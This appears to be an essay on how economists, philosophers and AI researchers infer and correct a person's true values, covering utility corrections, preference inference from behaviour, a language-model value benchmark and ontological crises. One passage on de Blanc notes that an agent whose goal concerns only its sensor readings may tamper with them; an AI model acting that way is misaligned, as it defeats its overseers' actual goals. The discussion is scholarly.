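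Suppose Marta's starting point is her bad back, so that full health would be a gain and death a loss. Let u be the utility of life with the bad back, on the scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. A successful operation would gain her 1 − u, and dying would cost her u. She is indifferent, so the weighted gain must equal the weighted loss:

w<sup>+</sup>(0.85) × (1 − u) = 2.25 × w<sup>−</sup>(0.15) × u

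With the students' median figures, the 85% chance of health gets a weight of about 0.654 and the 15% chance of death a weight of about 0.217. Solving for u gives

u = w<sup>+</sup>(0.85) / (w<sup>+</sup>(0.85) + 2.25 × w<sup>−</sup>(0.15)) = 0.654 / (0.654 + 2.25 × 0.217) ≈ 0.57

The correction lowers the figure from 0.85 to 0.57. The reasoning is that Marta exaggerates the risk of death and then gives death more than double weight because it is a loss. If she would still consider the operation, her back must bother her a great deal.

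### How much depends on the assumptions

Marta never said that her bad back was her starting point. In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) also worked out the correction for other starting points. If Marta starts from full health, the bad back and death are both losses, so loss aversion affects both equally and cancels out, and her figure is 0.78. If she starts from death, everything else is a gain and her figure is 0.65. Van Osch and colleagues think the health state itself is the most plausible starting point, because the gamble holds it fixed while the probabilities vary, but they admit that little is known about how people settle on a starting point.

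The 2.25 is also uncertain. *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) collects estimates that include one of 1.31, from 17 studies of gambles with money. Using 1.31 would put Marta's back at 0.70. A larger 2024 review by Alexander Brown and colleagues found a figure between the earlier estimates and 2.25.

| What the economist assumes about Marta | Life with the bad back |
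|---|---|
| She follows expected utility theory | 0.85 |
| She sees the back and death as losses from full health | 0.78 |
| She misjudges probabilities, but her aversion to loss is a real preference | 0.75 |
| She starts from her bad back and weighs losses 1.31 times as heavily | 0.70 |
| She sees the back and full health as gains over death | 0.65 |
| She starts from her bad back and weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily | 0.57 |

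An independent sign that a correction had worked would help. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that their correction removed the discrepancy between two ways of eliciting utilities that should agree. Van Osch and colleagues used both the gamble and the time trade-off to ask 45 healthy people about six states of rheumatoid arthritis. The gamble agreed best with the trade-off when the correction assumed that people took death as their starting point. But van Osch and colleagues argue that the trade-off utilities are too high, and prefer the correction that takes the health state as the starting point, even though it agrees less well with the trade-off.

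Corrected figures can also agree without being accurate. Lipman and colleagues report a study in which correction brought the trade-off and the gamble close together, at 0.442 and 0.456 respectively. They worry that the correction may simply push all the figures toward the middle of the scale.

### Which number is her value?

If 0.57 is the true utility of Marta's life with a bad back, then under expected utility theory she should accept any operation with a better than 57% chance of success, even one with a 40% risk of death. But Marta told the researcher that the highest risk she would accept was 15%. She may well have been somewhat confused about probabilities, but it is hard to believe that confusion explains the whole gap.

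The correction adjusts for both misjudged probabilities and loss aversion, which deserve different treatment. Misjudging a probability looks like a mistake. If a statistician showed Marta that she had been treating a 15% risk as 22%, she would probably want to change her answer. But Lipman and colleagues point out that loss aversion could be a real preference, and that society might reasonably value preventing a loss of health more than producing an equal gain. Marta could understand the odds and still mind losing her current life more than she would enjoy being cured. If the economist corrects only her probabilities, she comes out indifferent when the operation has a 75% chance of success.

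The right figure depends partly on what it is for. Lipman and colleagues note that the gamble was designed to measure how people feel about states of health, not about risk. A health ministry that wants to know how much a bad back bothers people might want to remove Marta's fear of operations from the figure, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate on her should take that fear into account. So 0.57 could be a fair estimate of how much her back bothers her and still be a poor guide to whether she should have surgery.

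Bleichrodt and colleagues intended the corrected figures for recommending decisions, but only when it is impossible to sit down with people and work through their biases together. They also say in their summary that they are speculating about the size of the biases. The proposal is modest, and it is reasonable if the alternative is to treat the raw answers as free of error. It does not justify telling Marta, when she is available to talk, that her real number is 0.57.

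Some answers do not fit on the scale. Van Osch and colleagues dropped two of their 45 respondents, who could not complete a related set of gambles about years of life. One objection was religious: "God decides what will happen, not I." The researchers could hardly have entered this as a number, but it states a value more clearly than anything else in the study.

The choice between corrected and uncorrected weights affects other people too. Lipman and colleagues imagine a treatment that costs €20,000 a year for 30 years and restores full health to patients who have trouble walking. With the uncorrected gamble weights, it costs €68,027 for each QALY gained. With the corrected weights it costs €36,765, because the patients seem worse off before treatment and so gain more from it. A health service could fund the treatment at the lower figure and refuse it at the higher one. As of 2019, no country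 had adopted the corrections in its guidelines.

### Leaving out suspect choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed judging what is better for a person directly from her choices, without looking for a hidden preference behind them. One option counts as better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold across many situations, including ones that differ only in incidental ways, such as the order of dishes on a menu. If Marta takes fruit when the fruit is at the front of the counter and cake when the cake is, neither counts as better for her.

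Before making the comparison, the planner may exclude situations where there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the street and step in front of a car coming from the right. Stepping into the road doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, since they didn't know the car was coming.

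This method improves on the operation formula in one respect, because it never uses a number that Marta did not give. But it often produces no ranking in the cases where a planner most wants help. Suppose again that Marta accepts the operation after hearing the surgeon's number and refuses it after seeing his film of a funeral. The planner has no ranking unless he discards one of these choices, and he cannot justify discarding either by saying that the presentation was inaccurate.

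Her smoking raises the same difficulty. In the morning she resolves to quit, and after dinner she lights a cigarette. The planner could discard the evening choice because the smell of coffee sets off her craving. Psychologists can show by experiment that the smell has this effect, but not that her choices under a craving tell us nothing about what is good for her. If the planner discards the evening choice, he is relying on a judgment that the morning choice is the better guide to her good. Many people would agree with that judgment, but he did not get it from her choices.

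Thaler and Sunstein meant their standard, "as judged by themselves", for similar cases. Their best-known example is a school cafeteria in which children tend to take whatever they see first. The manager has to put something first, so she may as well choose the arrangement that the children would judge best for themselves. But it is unclear which of their judgments counts. Children who find fruit at the front may be content with it, but they might also have been content with cake if that had been there instead. Thaler and Sunstein define bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This definition raises the same difficulties as the full-information theories, and a judge who met these conditions would not be quite the same person as the child in the cafeteria.

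### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues doubt that a customer who takes the cake because it is at the front has made an error. She knows what cake and fruit are, and she has not miscalculated. Seeing the cake made her want it. With a perfect memory and unlimited powers of reasoning, she might still want whatever was in front of her.

Economists who say that she has a true preference, unaffected by the display, therefore assume more than that people make mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that these economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has a consistent ranking of everything, and the shell distorts that ranking when the person chooses. Psychologists have plenty of evidence about how attention, memory and mood affect choice, but according to Infante and colleagues, nobody has produced comparable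 evidence of the inner agent. Economists have kept it from the textbook theory that the psychological findings were supposed to have discredited.

On this view, there may be no answer to whether Marta's value is really 0.85 or 0.57. Perhaps she had never compared a bad back with a risk of death until someone asked her to. If she made up her mind on the spot, using whatever the question brought to mind, she had no earlier value that her answer could have distorted.

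Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* that economists can purify preferences without believing in any such agent. They need only identify particular mistakes and ask what the person would prefer without them. Marta's doctor can work out that she would not want the herbs if she knew they did nothing, without supposing that a perfectly consistent Marta lives inside the actual one.

Hausman is right about the herbs, because we can recognize that mistake independently of Marta's choice, by checking her beliefs against the medical evidence. His defense works much less well where the only sign of a mistake is that her choices are inconsistent. If she accepts the operation under one description and refuses it under another, she is not following a single stable ranking, but we do not know which answer to keep or whether some underlying ranking would explain both.

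In *Ethics is not geometry*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Phil Goetz argues that even the distinction between a bias and a preference breaks down. He retells a possibly apocryphal story about a psychology professor who paced while lecturing. His students agreed to look interested when he moved to the left side of the room and bored when he moved right. By the end of the term he was giving his whole lecture from the front left corner, and was surprised when they asked him why.

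Standing in the corner got the professor what he presumably wanted, an attentive class, but he had no belief about the corner that an interviewer could have recorded. Suppose he keeps standing there the next term, in front of students who don't know about the trick. Goetz asks whether the professor now has a bias toward the left side, a preference for attention, or a preference that has turned into a bias, and answers that there is no fact of the matter.

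Goetz also thinks people sort errors from values inconsistently. Evolution presumably gave humans a desire for sex because sex led to children, yet few people say a couple using contraception is making an error. They take the couple to want sex, whatever the desire evolved for. By the same rule, someone who fears every snake-shaped object, including friendly mechanical snakes, would be expressing a value, but most people would call that fear a mistake.

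Goetz concludes from cases like these that a value consists of a person's knowledge, way of reasoning and surroundings together, so that changing any of them gives her a different value. This goes too far. If Marta takes a statistics course and gets better at judging the risks of surgery, it would be strange to say that she no longer values her health as she did before. She could describe the same aim before and after the course, and the course helps her pursue it. The professor's habit is different because he has no description of his own that would tell us which part of it to keep. Many ordinary preferences probably lie between the two.

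### One choice, three explanations

The problem is worse for anyone who can observe only behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* because some AI researchers hope to use inverse reinforcement learning, in which machines learn what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. A planner, p, is the decision rule that turns the scores into behavior, and it contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

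Suppose a surgeon offers Marta an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, and she declines. Three very different pairs of goals and decision rules would each lead her to decline.

| Score for declining | Score for the operation | Her decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Do whatever has the highest score |
| −1 | 0 | Do whatever has the lowest score |
| 0 | 0 | Decline, whatever the scores are |

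If she picks the option with the highest score, she wants to keep her bad back and gets what she wants. If she picks the one with the lowest score, she wants the operation and always does the opposite of what she wants. If she declines regardless of the scores, she may want nothing at all. The same reasoning applies to everything she does in her life. If we give a score of 1 to whatever Marta does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and assume she picks the highest score, she comes out as perfectly rational. If we reverse both the scores and the rule, she comes out as always choosing what she wants least, with exactly the same behavior.

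More observation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Marta would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations still fit. Asking her does not help either, because what she says is also behavior. If she says she wants to live, an observer who thinks she always acts against her wishes can explain that as another act against her wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot rule out these silly explanations by preferring the simplest one, as scientists routinely do when several theories fit their data. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any explanation that fits Marta's behavior can generate that behavior, so it cannot be much simpler than a bare description of what she does. But adding a line or two to a bare description, such as "give a score of 1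 to whatever she does", turns it into one of the silly explanations. The silly explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits her behavior can be.

The sensible explanation is that Marta wants to be alive and healthy but misjudges risks in certain ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to include such details. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was very short.

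The problem remains even if we reject the conjecture. We can take the sensible explanation of Marta's behavior and reverse both its goals and its decision rule by adding little more than two minus signs, and the result predicts the same behavior. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Marta wants health and pursues it imperfectly, or wants illness and acts against that goal, though imperfectly.

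The operation formula has the same problem on a small scale. The weights for probabilities and losses describe how Marta decides, and u describes what she wants. Her single answer fits a u of 0.3 if she weighs losses about 7 times as heavily as gains, and a u of 0.9 if she weighs them about a third as heavily. The formula gives 0.57 only because the economist assumed a loss weight of 2.25. He could ask Marta more questions to estimate her own loss aversion, as some researchers do, but he would then have to assume that she treats losses the same way in each question.

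### Who breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions. These concern what people are likely to want, or what counts as a reasonable choice, and nobody could derive them from behavior alone. We might assume that people generally want to stay alive, that Marta chooses better when she is calm, that regret is a sign of a mistake, or that she usually means what she tells her doctor. Any of these assumptions would count against the explanation that she wants to die and keeps failing.

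People rely on such assumptions constantly. Marta's friends can often tell when she is acting out of character, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as evidence that people already share assumptions of the right kind. Their result shows that inferring Marta's values from her behavior requires assumptions that the behavior alone can't supply. It doesn't show that she has no values or that nobody can know them.

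People differ in how they explain behavior and in which choices they consider rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. They also cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This disagreement matters for purification because economists use expected utility theory to decide which choices are errors. If Marta understood the theory and still rejected it, an economist who corrected her choices to fit it would be replacing her standard of good reasoning with his own.

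In the methods above, someone other than Marta supplies most of the assumptions. Bleichrodt and colleagues choose the theory of rational choice and take their estimate of her loss aversion from students who gambled for money. Bernheim and Rangel's planner decides which situations to discard. Thaler and Sunstein describe the ideal chooser. Marta could instead say which of her choices she considers mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

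These are good reasons to ask her more than once, and in more than one way, but not to leave her out. If Marta says that she was confused about the 15% but not about her fear of dying, she has told the economist which of his two adjustments to keep. He could not have learned this from her choice, and a corrected figure based on her answer is much more plausibly hers than one based on the median of 25 students.

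### Which pattern a language model picks up

AI systems that learn about people from examples must also favor some explanations over others, whether or not anyone deliberately chose their assumptions. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which explanations language models favor. In one of their examples, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take the time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to practice family medicine. An AI healthcare assistant could conclude that the patient values making her own informed decisions, or that she likes family doctors.

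The experiment creates such coincidences on purpose. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user, who might always prefer a formal AI assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that puts justice first. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the styles are swapped, so that the assistant that avoids harm is informal and the one that puts justice first is formal. If the model picks the informal assistant, it has followed the value rather than the style. Ashkinaze and colleagues used eleven values, including honesty-related duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and social values such as tradition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and paired them with twenty features that people had rated as shallow.

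They tested nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. Across more than 100,000 predictions, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did worse than guessing, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. The rate varied by value and was 51% for tradition. Showing the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because each new example contained the same coincidence and so fitted both explanations equally well.

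Nothing in the examples shows that the user cared about harm and not about formal writing, so it is not quite right to say that the models got the answer wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues decided to count the value as the right answer, but they acknowledge that it is not always reasonable to expect a model to choose it. They measured which assumption the models fall back on when the evidence supports both equally, and these models usually fell back on the superficial one.

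But a difference of convention cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers explicitly told the models to go by the deeper value, the figure rose only to 33%. When they asked the models to reason step by step, it fell to 25%, apparently because much of the reasoning was about the surface features. The models did well on a separate task in which the researchers named the values for them, so their difficulty seems to have been in working out which value lay behind a series of choices rather than in applying it.

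We do not know how well people would do at this. In one check on the test materials, human participants predicted the choice that matched the user's value 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them the value beforehand. The nine models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 30% figure may not hold for current systems.

Someone like Marta would have trouble noticing this kind of mistake. An assistant that had watched her choose doctors might keep recommending family practices, which would match her past choices. It might never suggest the surgeon who would have sat down with her and explained what a 15% risk of death means.

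## Values restated when the belief beneath them fails

Suppose Marta buys the plot next to her husband's so that their souls can reunite, later stops believing in souls, and dies without telling anyone whether she still wants to be buried there. Her executor might decide that the wish is void because no souls will reunite. He might bury her beside her husband anyway and consider the wish satisfied. Or he might conclude that she mainly wanted people to remember the two of them together, sell the plot, and pay for a bench with both their names on it.

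The executor can't look for another means to the same end, as Marta's doctor did with the herbs, because if the grave was only a means to a reunion, no other means would work either. Suppose the reunion was worth 10 to the woman who wanted the grave, and the plot costs 2. If there are no souls, the reunion can't happen, so the plot is worth 0 − 2 = −2 and the executor should sell it. That seems a callous reading of her wish, because most of us suspect that she wanted more from the grave than a meeting that happened to require it. Reformulation restates the end itself to reflect this suspicion.

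### Carrying old utilities into a new model

De Blanc (2011) describes a formal version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A programmer defines an artificial agent's goal in terms of the agent's model of the world, and the agent then adopts a better model that lacks the things the goal refers to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things a model treats as existing. In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms at all.

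The programmer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because programmers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent whose goal concerns only its readings may tamper with them. Similarly, if Marta had only wanted to feel that she was with her husband, a hallucination on her deathbed would have satisfied her.

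De Blanc's own solution is a map, φ, from the states of the new model back to the states of the old one. To evaluate a new state, the agent finds the old state it corresponds to and looks up the utility there. Some new states correspond partly to one old state and partly to another, so φ assigns probabilities and the new utility is a weighted average:

U<sub>new</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>t</sub> φ(t | s) × U<sub>old</sub>(t)

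where φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t.

A good map preserves predictions. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back with a second map, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc runs the same check in the other direction, compares what the two models predict the agent will see, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

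He tests this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five places. The best map that de Blanc's program found gives these results:

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Utility |
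|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The new middle place has no counterpart in the old corridor, so the map splits it between the two old middle places. That makes no difference to an agent that cares only about the right end. But if the agent had rated the four old places 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, the new middle place would get a utility of about 0.6, although the agent had no view about it.

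De Blanc allows, with some reluctance, that the agent might instead stand one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than it thought. The old goal can't rule this out. In a corridor of four places, the right end is also the place three steps from the left end, so an agent that gave that place a utility of 1 never had to choose between the two descriptions. In a corridor of five, they refer to different places. De Blanc's criterion favors the end, presumably because the agent can see when it is at one, but that depends on its sensors, not its goal. Even with the criterion fixed, the program settled on several different maps when started from different random values, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs.

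He calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too long to compute for large models. It has a worse fault in Marta's case. A believer and an unbeliever expect to see the same coffin, the same stone and the same visitors on Sundays. A map that matched their expectations would pair a burial in a world without souls with the same burial in a world with them, and the full 10 would carry over. But that would happen only because the reunion made no difference that the living could observe, and Marta had said she wanted the reunion.

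Some concepts safely survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who expect the same observations but explain them by different hidden variables, each of which accounts for every connection between the observations. They prove that the first agent can be sure her variable is recoverable from the second agent's, whatever his is, only if hers can be worked out from any single observation. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets this condition because anyone can measure it from any of several widely separated portions of the gas. A soul that leaves no observable trace fails the condition, so although something might still take its place in Marta's new picture of the world, she has no guarantee of finding it.

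### Rescuing and rewinding

People rarely seem to suffer ontological crises, and Wei Dai (2012) suggests why in *Ontological crisis in humans*. He imagines a robot that collects spare change until a prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics. The robot's goal is defined in terms of coins, but the new model contains only particles, so the robot crashes. Humans also think in terms of themselves, other people and ordinary objects, none of which are basic items in physics. Dai thinks they don't crash because they keep this everyday picture and consult physics where it helps. He doubts that this will work if people one day copy themselves or merge their minds, and he thinks there may be no principled way to translate our values.

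The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, since a world without God is just the old picture with the number of gods set to zero. By that standard Marta's crisis is mild too, because her husband and the grave are both still in her picture. But how bad the crisis is must also depend on how much she had staked on the missing item. A commenter on the post imagines someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure ahead of everything else. If that person stops believing in God, the things they had always ignored are all they have left to care about.

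Yudkowsky is more hopeful in the Arbital essay *Rescuing the utility function*. His example is people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He recommends that they conclude that warm things consisted of moving particles all along, rather than mourn the loss of warmth. By default, he thinks, if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. In his view, someone who says "there is no such thing as heat" is making a value judgment that only irreducible heat would be worth having, even though she seems to be reporting a discovery in physics.

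This is convincing about warmth because the heat in the bathwater still exists. But Marta has stopped believing that souls exist, rather than learning that they consist of something else. Another commenter on Dai's post makes the same distinction, and argues that learning something isn't real is much harder to cope with than learning it isn't fundamental.

Yudkowsky has separate advice for values that rest on a false theory. Suppose people who loved warmth had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could give up on warmth, or look for whatever most resembles caloric, such as electricity. They could also go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the theory and attach that feeling to the facts. He calls this last option "rewind and rescue", and prefers it for someone who thought that goodness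 was whatever God wanted and then stops believing in God. An executor who looked for the nearest thing to a soul might bury Marta with her husband's letters. If he rewound, he would go back to what she felt before she explained it by souls, presumably that she loved her husband and didn't want to be apart from him.

Rewinding only works if the feeling came before the theory. If Marta learned about souls as a girl, she never loved her husband without expecting to see him again, so there is no earlier point to return to. Yudkowsky's alternative test is to ask what we would have valued if we had always known the truth and nobody had told us to despair over it. But Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, point out that what a person can value depends on the concepts she uses. A Marta who grew up without the concept of a soul might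 have married someone else, or asked for cremation.

Rewinding can also discard too much. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery. If we undid every conviction people reached through a factual mistake, we might lose the belief that all sapient beings should have rights. He leaves open how many of a person's explicit moral theories to keep. He also admits that a person who stops caring about warmth and a person who comes to care about moving particles are equally consistent, so wanting to be consistent is no reason to become one rather than the other. He argues for rescue by appealing to the intuitions of people who haven't made up their minds. That is a reasonable way to advise Marta while she is alive, but after her death the executor can consult only his own intuitions.

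### One heir, several or none

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, explains more generally why values come to need restating. Its example is death. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police robot still using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Franklin and colleagues think that all concepts outside mathematics are collections of correlated features, and that for any concept those features can stop occurring together. They propose concept extrapolation, which extends the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

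That leaves open which features matter most. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong says that an old concept may have one successor or several. The everyday idea of heat has two, the physicist's temperature and the study of how heat feels. The ancient elements of air and fire have no real successor, though the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will fall still holds. His favorite moral example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The result contradicts what the writers intended, but he thinks a fairly straight path connects the two. He concedes that what counts as extending a concept well is itself a value judgment.

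Marta's plot beside her husband's would put her body near his and her name next to his, give visitors a single place to go, perhaps keep a promise and, as she believed, reunite them. If there are no souls, the plot can't reunite them, but it can still do the rest, and nobody has to choose among those purposes unless the plot can't serve them all. If her husband had drowned and his grave were empty, for example, the plot would still put her name next to his, but her body wouldn't be near his.

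When several extensions are plausible, Armstrong suggests a compromise that satisfies all of them fairly well. For Marta's executor, this favors the burial, which gives her everything she might have wanted except the reunion, whereas the bench serves only the wish for remembrance. If her wish for burial is in fact void, the burial wastes the price of a plot. Armstrong says such compromises don't really work when the extensions are direct opposites. If Marta's loss of faith had left her hating churchyards, the executor would have to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

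### Parfit and Johnston on what identity is for

Almost everyone's concern for their own future may rest on a belief like Marta's. Parfit (1973) observes in *Later selves and moral principles* that most of us seem to believe that any future person must be either us or someone else, whatever happens. Much appears to depend on this, and *Lidské identity, lidské hodnoty* ("Human Identities, Human Values"), a Czech study of Parfit's theory, gives pride and shame as examples. I can be proud of an achievement only if I am the person who achieved it.

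Even people who believe in souls disagree about whether a soul that lasts through every change would make someone the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* contrasts Plato with Lucretius, who thought a person is essentially a union of body and soul. If Lucretius was right, then even if Marta's soul met her husband's after their bodies had decayed, neither Marta nor her husband would be there.

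Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that there is no soul or other deep further fact, and that a person's survival just consists in physical and psychological continuity, such as having enough of the same brain, memories and character. In his best-known case, surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body. Two people wake up, and both remember his life and share his character. He can't be both of them, because they are two people, and there is no reason for him to be one rather than the other. Parfit concludes that he is neither. But if only one operation had succeeded, the man's connection with that person would have counted as survival. He has the same connection with each of the two, so the outcome can't be as bad for him as death. Parfit argues that this connection is what matters, rather than identity.

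Many of these connections weaken over the years, and Parfit thinks our attitudes should change accordingly. It may not be irrational to care less about one's distant future. A ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a brawl at twenty may no longer deserve punishment. Parfit found this a relief and wrote that he became less troubled by the prospect of his own death.

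Mark Johnston replied in "Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves" (1997) that our ordinary concerns never depended on the deep further fact. People care about themselves, their friends and their families directly, without first working out what a person is. If asked, they may talk about souls, but their concern doesn't depend on what they say about souls, and refuting it gives them no reason to care less. Kowalczyk (2022), in "Johnston versus Johnston", describes the debate as being about the place of ordinary concerns in a naturalistic world.

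Johnston also attacked the principle that if identity just consists in other facts, only those other facts can matter. He argued that the same principle would imply that nothing matters, since everything about people arguably consists in facts about particles, and no fact about a particle matters in itself. Parfit answered that the principle applies only where we describe the same facts in two ways. Once we know about all the continuities, saying "he survived" only redescribes them, but saying that someone is in pain does more than redescribe some particles.

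I think Johnston is right about most of life. Children look forward to tomorrow long before they have a theory of persons. But he allows that the man whose brain the surgeons divide could reasonably care about both of the people who wake up as he would about himself. That extends ordinary concern to a case it had not had to cover before. Much as in the corridor case, "the person who will be me" and "the person who will continue my mental life" pick out the same person until somebody divides a brain.

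Their dispute suggests testing whether Marta valued the grave *as* the place where their souls would meet, or wanted to lie beside him and explained this by talking about souls. If she once told her sister that she wanted that plot "even if the priest is wrong", then souls were only her explanation, and her wish does not depend on them. If instead a priest had told her that souls reunite only from consecrated ground, and she had at once arranged to move both graves to another town, then she wanted the reunion, and the plot was a means to it.

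The evidence isn't always so clear. If Marta still wants the grave after she loses her faith, that counts in favor of the first reading, but the wish might also be a habit that has outlived its reason. Parfit admits that he would probably never lose the intuitive belief in the further fact, and compares himself to someone who is afraid when he looks down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, though he knows he is safe. Plenty of unbelievers want to lie beside their husbands, which shows that a person can have the wish without the belief, but not that Marta would. She may never have separated the two, in which case the test has no answer, just as there may be no single answer to what she would want if fully informed.

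### Changing the subject

Someone who restates Marta's wish keeps a phrase such as "to be with my husband" but gives it a new meaning. Rudolf Carnap thought that philosophers should do this openly. In 1950 he described explication, a procedure that replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept must also be fruitful for stating general laws and as simple as possible, but it only has to be similar to the old one. In his example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which had included whales, with one that excludes them and supports more generalizations.

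P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this changes the subject. Offering a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one, he said, is like handing a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but worse at each than a tool made for it. His answer is good when the old and new concepts serve the same purpose, as they did for the zoologists, who were classifying animals before and after the change. It is much less clear that a grave beside her husband does for Marta what a reunion would have done.

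Philosophers who work on conceptual engineering, the study of how we should revise our concepts, have tried to say when a revised concept is still about the same topic. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that topics are broader than meanings. People who want to extend marriage to same-sex couples and people who oppose it are arguing about the same thing, even if the word's meaning changes along the way. This seems right, and it counts against a claim in *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, that "helpfulness" is a different concept in a world with AI-generated misinformation. If the topic had changed too, someone who complained that an AI system built to the old standard was no longer helpful would be missing the point, but her complaint is clearly relevant.

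For Marta's wish, though, keeping to the same topic is too easy a standard to meet. Reuniting with her husband, lying beside him, mixing their ashes and sharing a bench are all ways of being together after death. The executor who buys the bench has kept to that topic but may well have failed to give her what she wanted.

Other philosophers look to a concept's function. Sally Haslanger asks what purposes we want our concepts to serve, and Michael Prinzing argued in 2018 that a revised concept avoids Strawson's objection if it still performs the old one's function. This explains why the criterion for "death" could change from the heart stopping to the brain stopping. Doctors and courts still needed to know when to stop treatment and when to start a murder inquiry. But Marta's wish had more than one function. It comforted her while she was alive, and a kind lie from the executor would have comforted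 her as well as a grave. It also expressed her loyalty to her husband, which the burial still does but the lie would not. To choose the second function over the first, we have to judge that loyalty was the point of the wish, and the appeal to function was meant to let us avoid that sort of judgment. Keeping an emotionally powerful phrase while quietly changing what it covers also comes close to what Charles Stevenson called persuasive definition.

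If Marta were alive, she could tell the executor which function mattered to her, or decide when he asked. Since she isn't, he has good reason to bury her beside her husband. She asked for that grave and, as far as he knows, never withdrew the request, and most plausible restatements of her wish support it. But without evidence like the remark to her sister, he shouldn't tell the family that lying beside her husband was all she ever meant.

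## Values that are one's own because one endorses them

If Marta were alive, the executor could read his version of her wish back to her and ask whether he had it right. On an endorsement account, a value is a person's own if she now endorses it in the right way, wherever it came from. Marta's acceptance could therefore make the corrected preference hers, as well as giving the executor evidence of what she had wanted. The account also implies that a craving she has had for thirty years might not be hers if she disowns it. Philosophers who accept this account disagree about what endorsing a desire involves.

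### Three ways to stand behind a desire

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson, *Free Will*, 1982). In his terms, a person's will is the desire that actually moves her to act, and a second-order volition is a desire that some particular desire be one's will. He calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton can be clever about getting what he wants and can have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which of them moves him to act.

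Frankfurt compares three drug addicts, all with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always loses. He wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. By identifying with this desire, he makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the craving, so he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He couldn't stop if he wanted to, but Frankfurt thinks his will is still his own because it is the will he wants.

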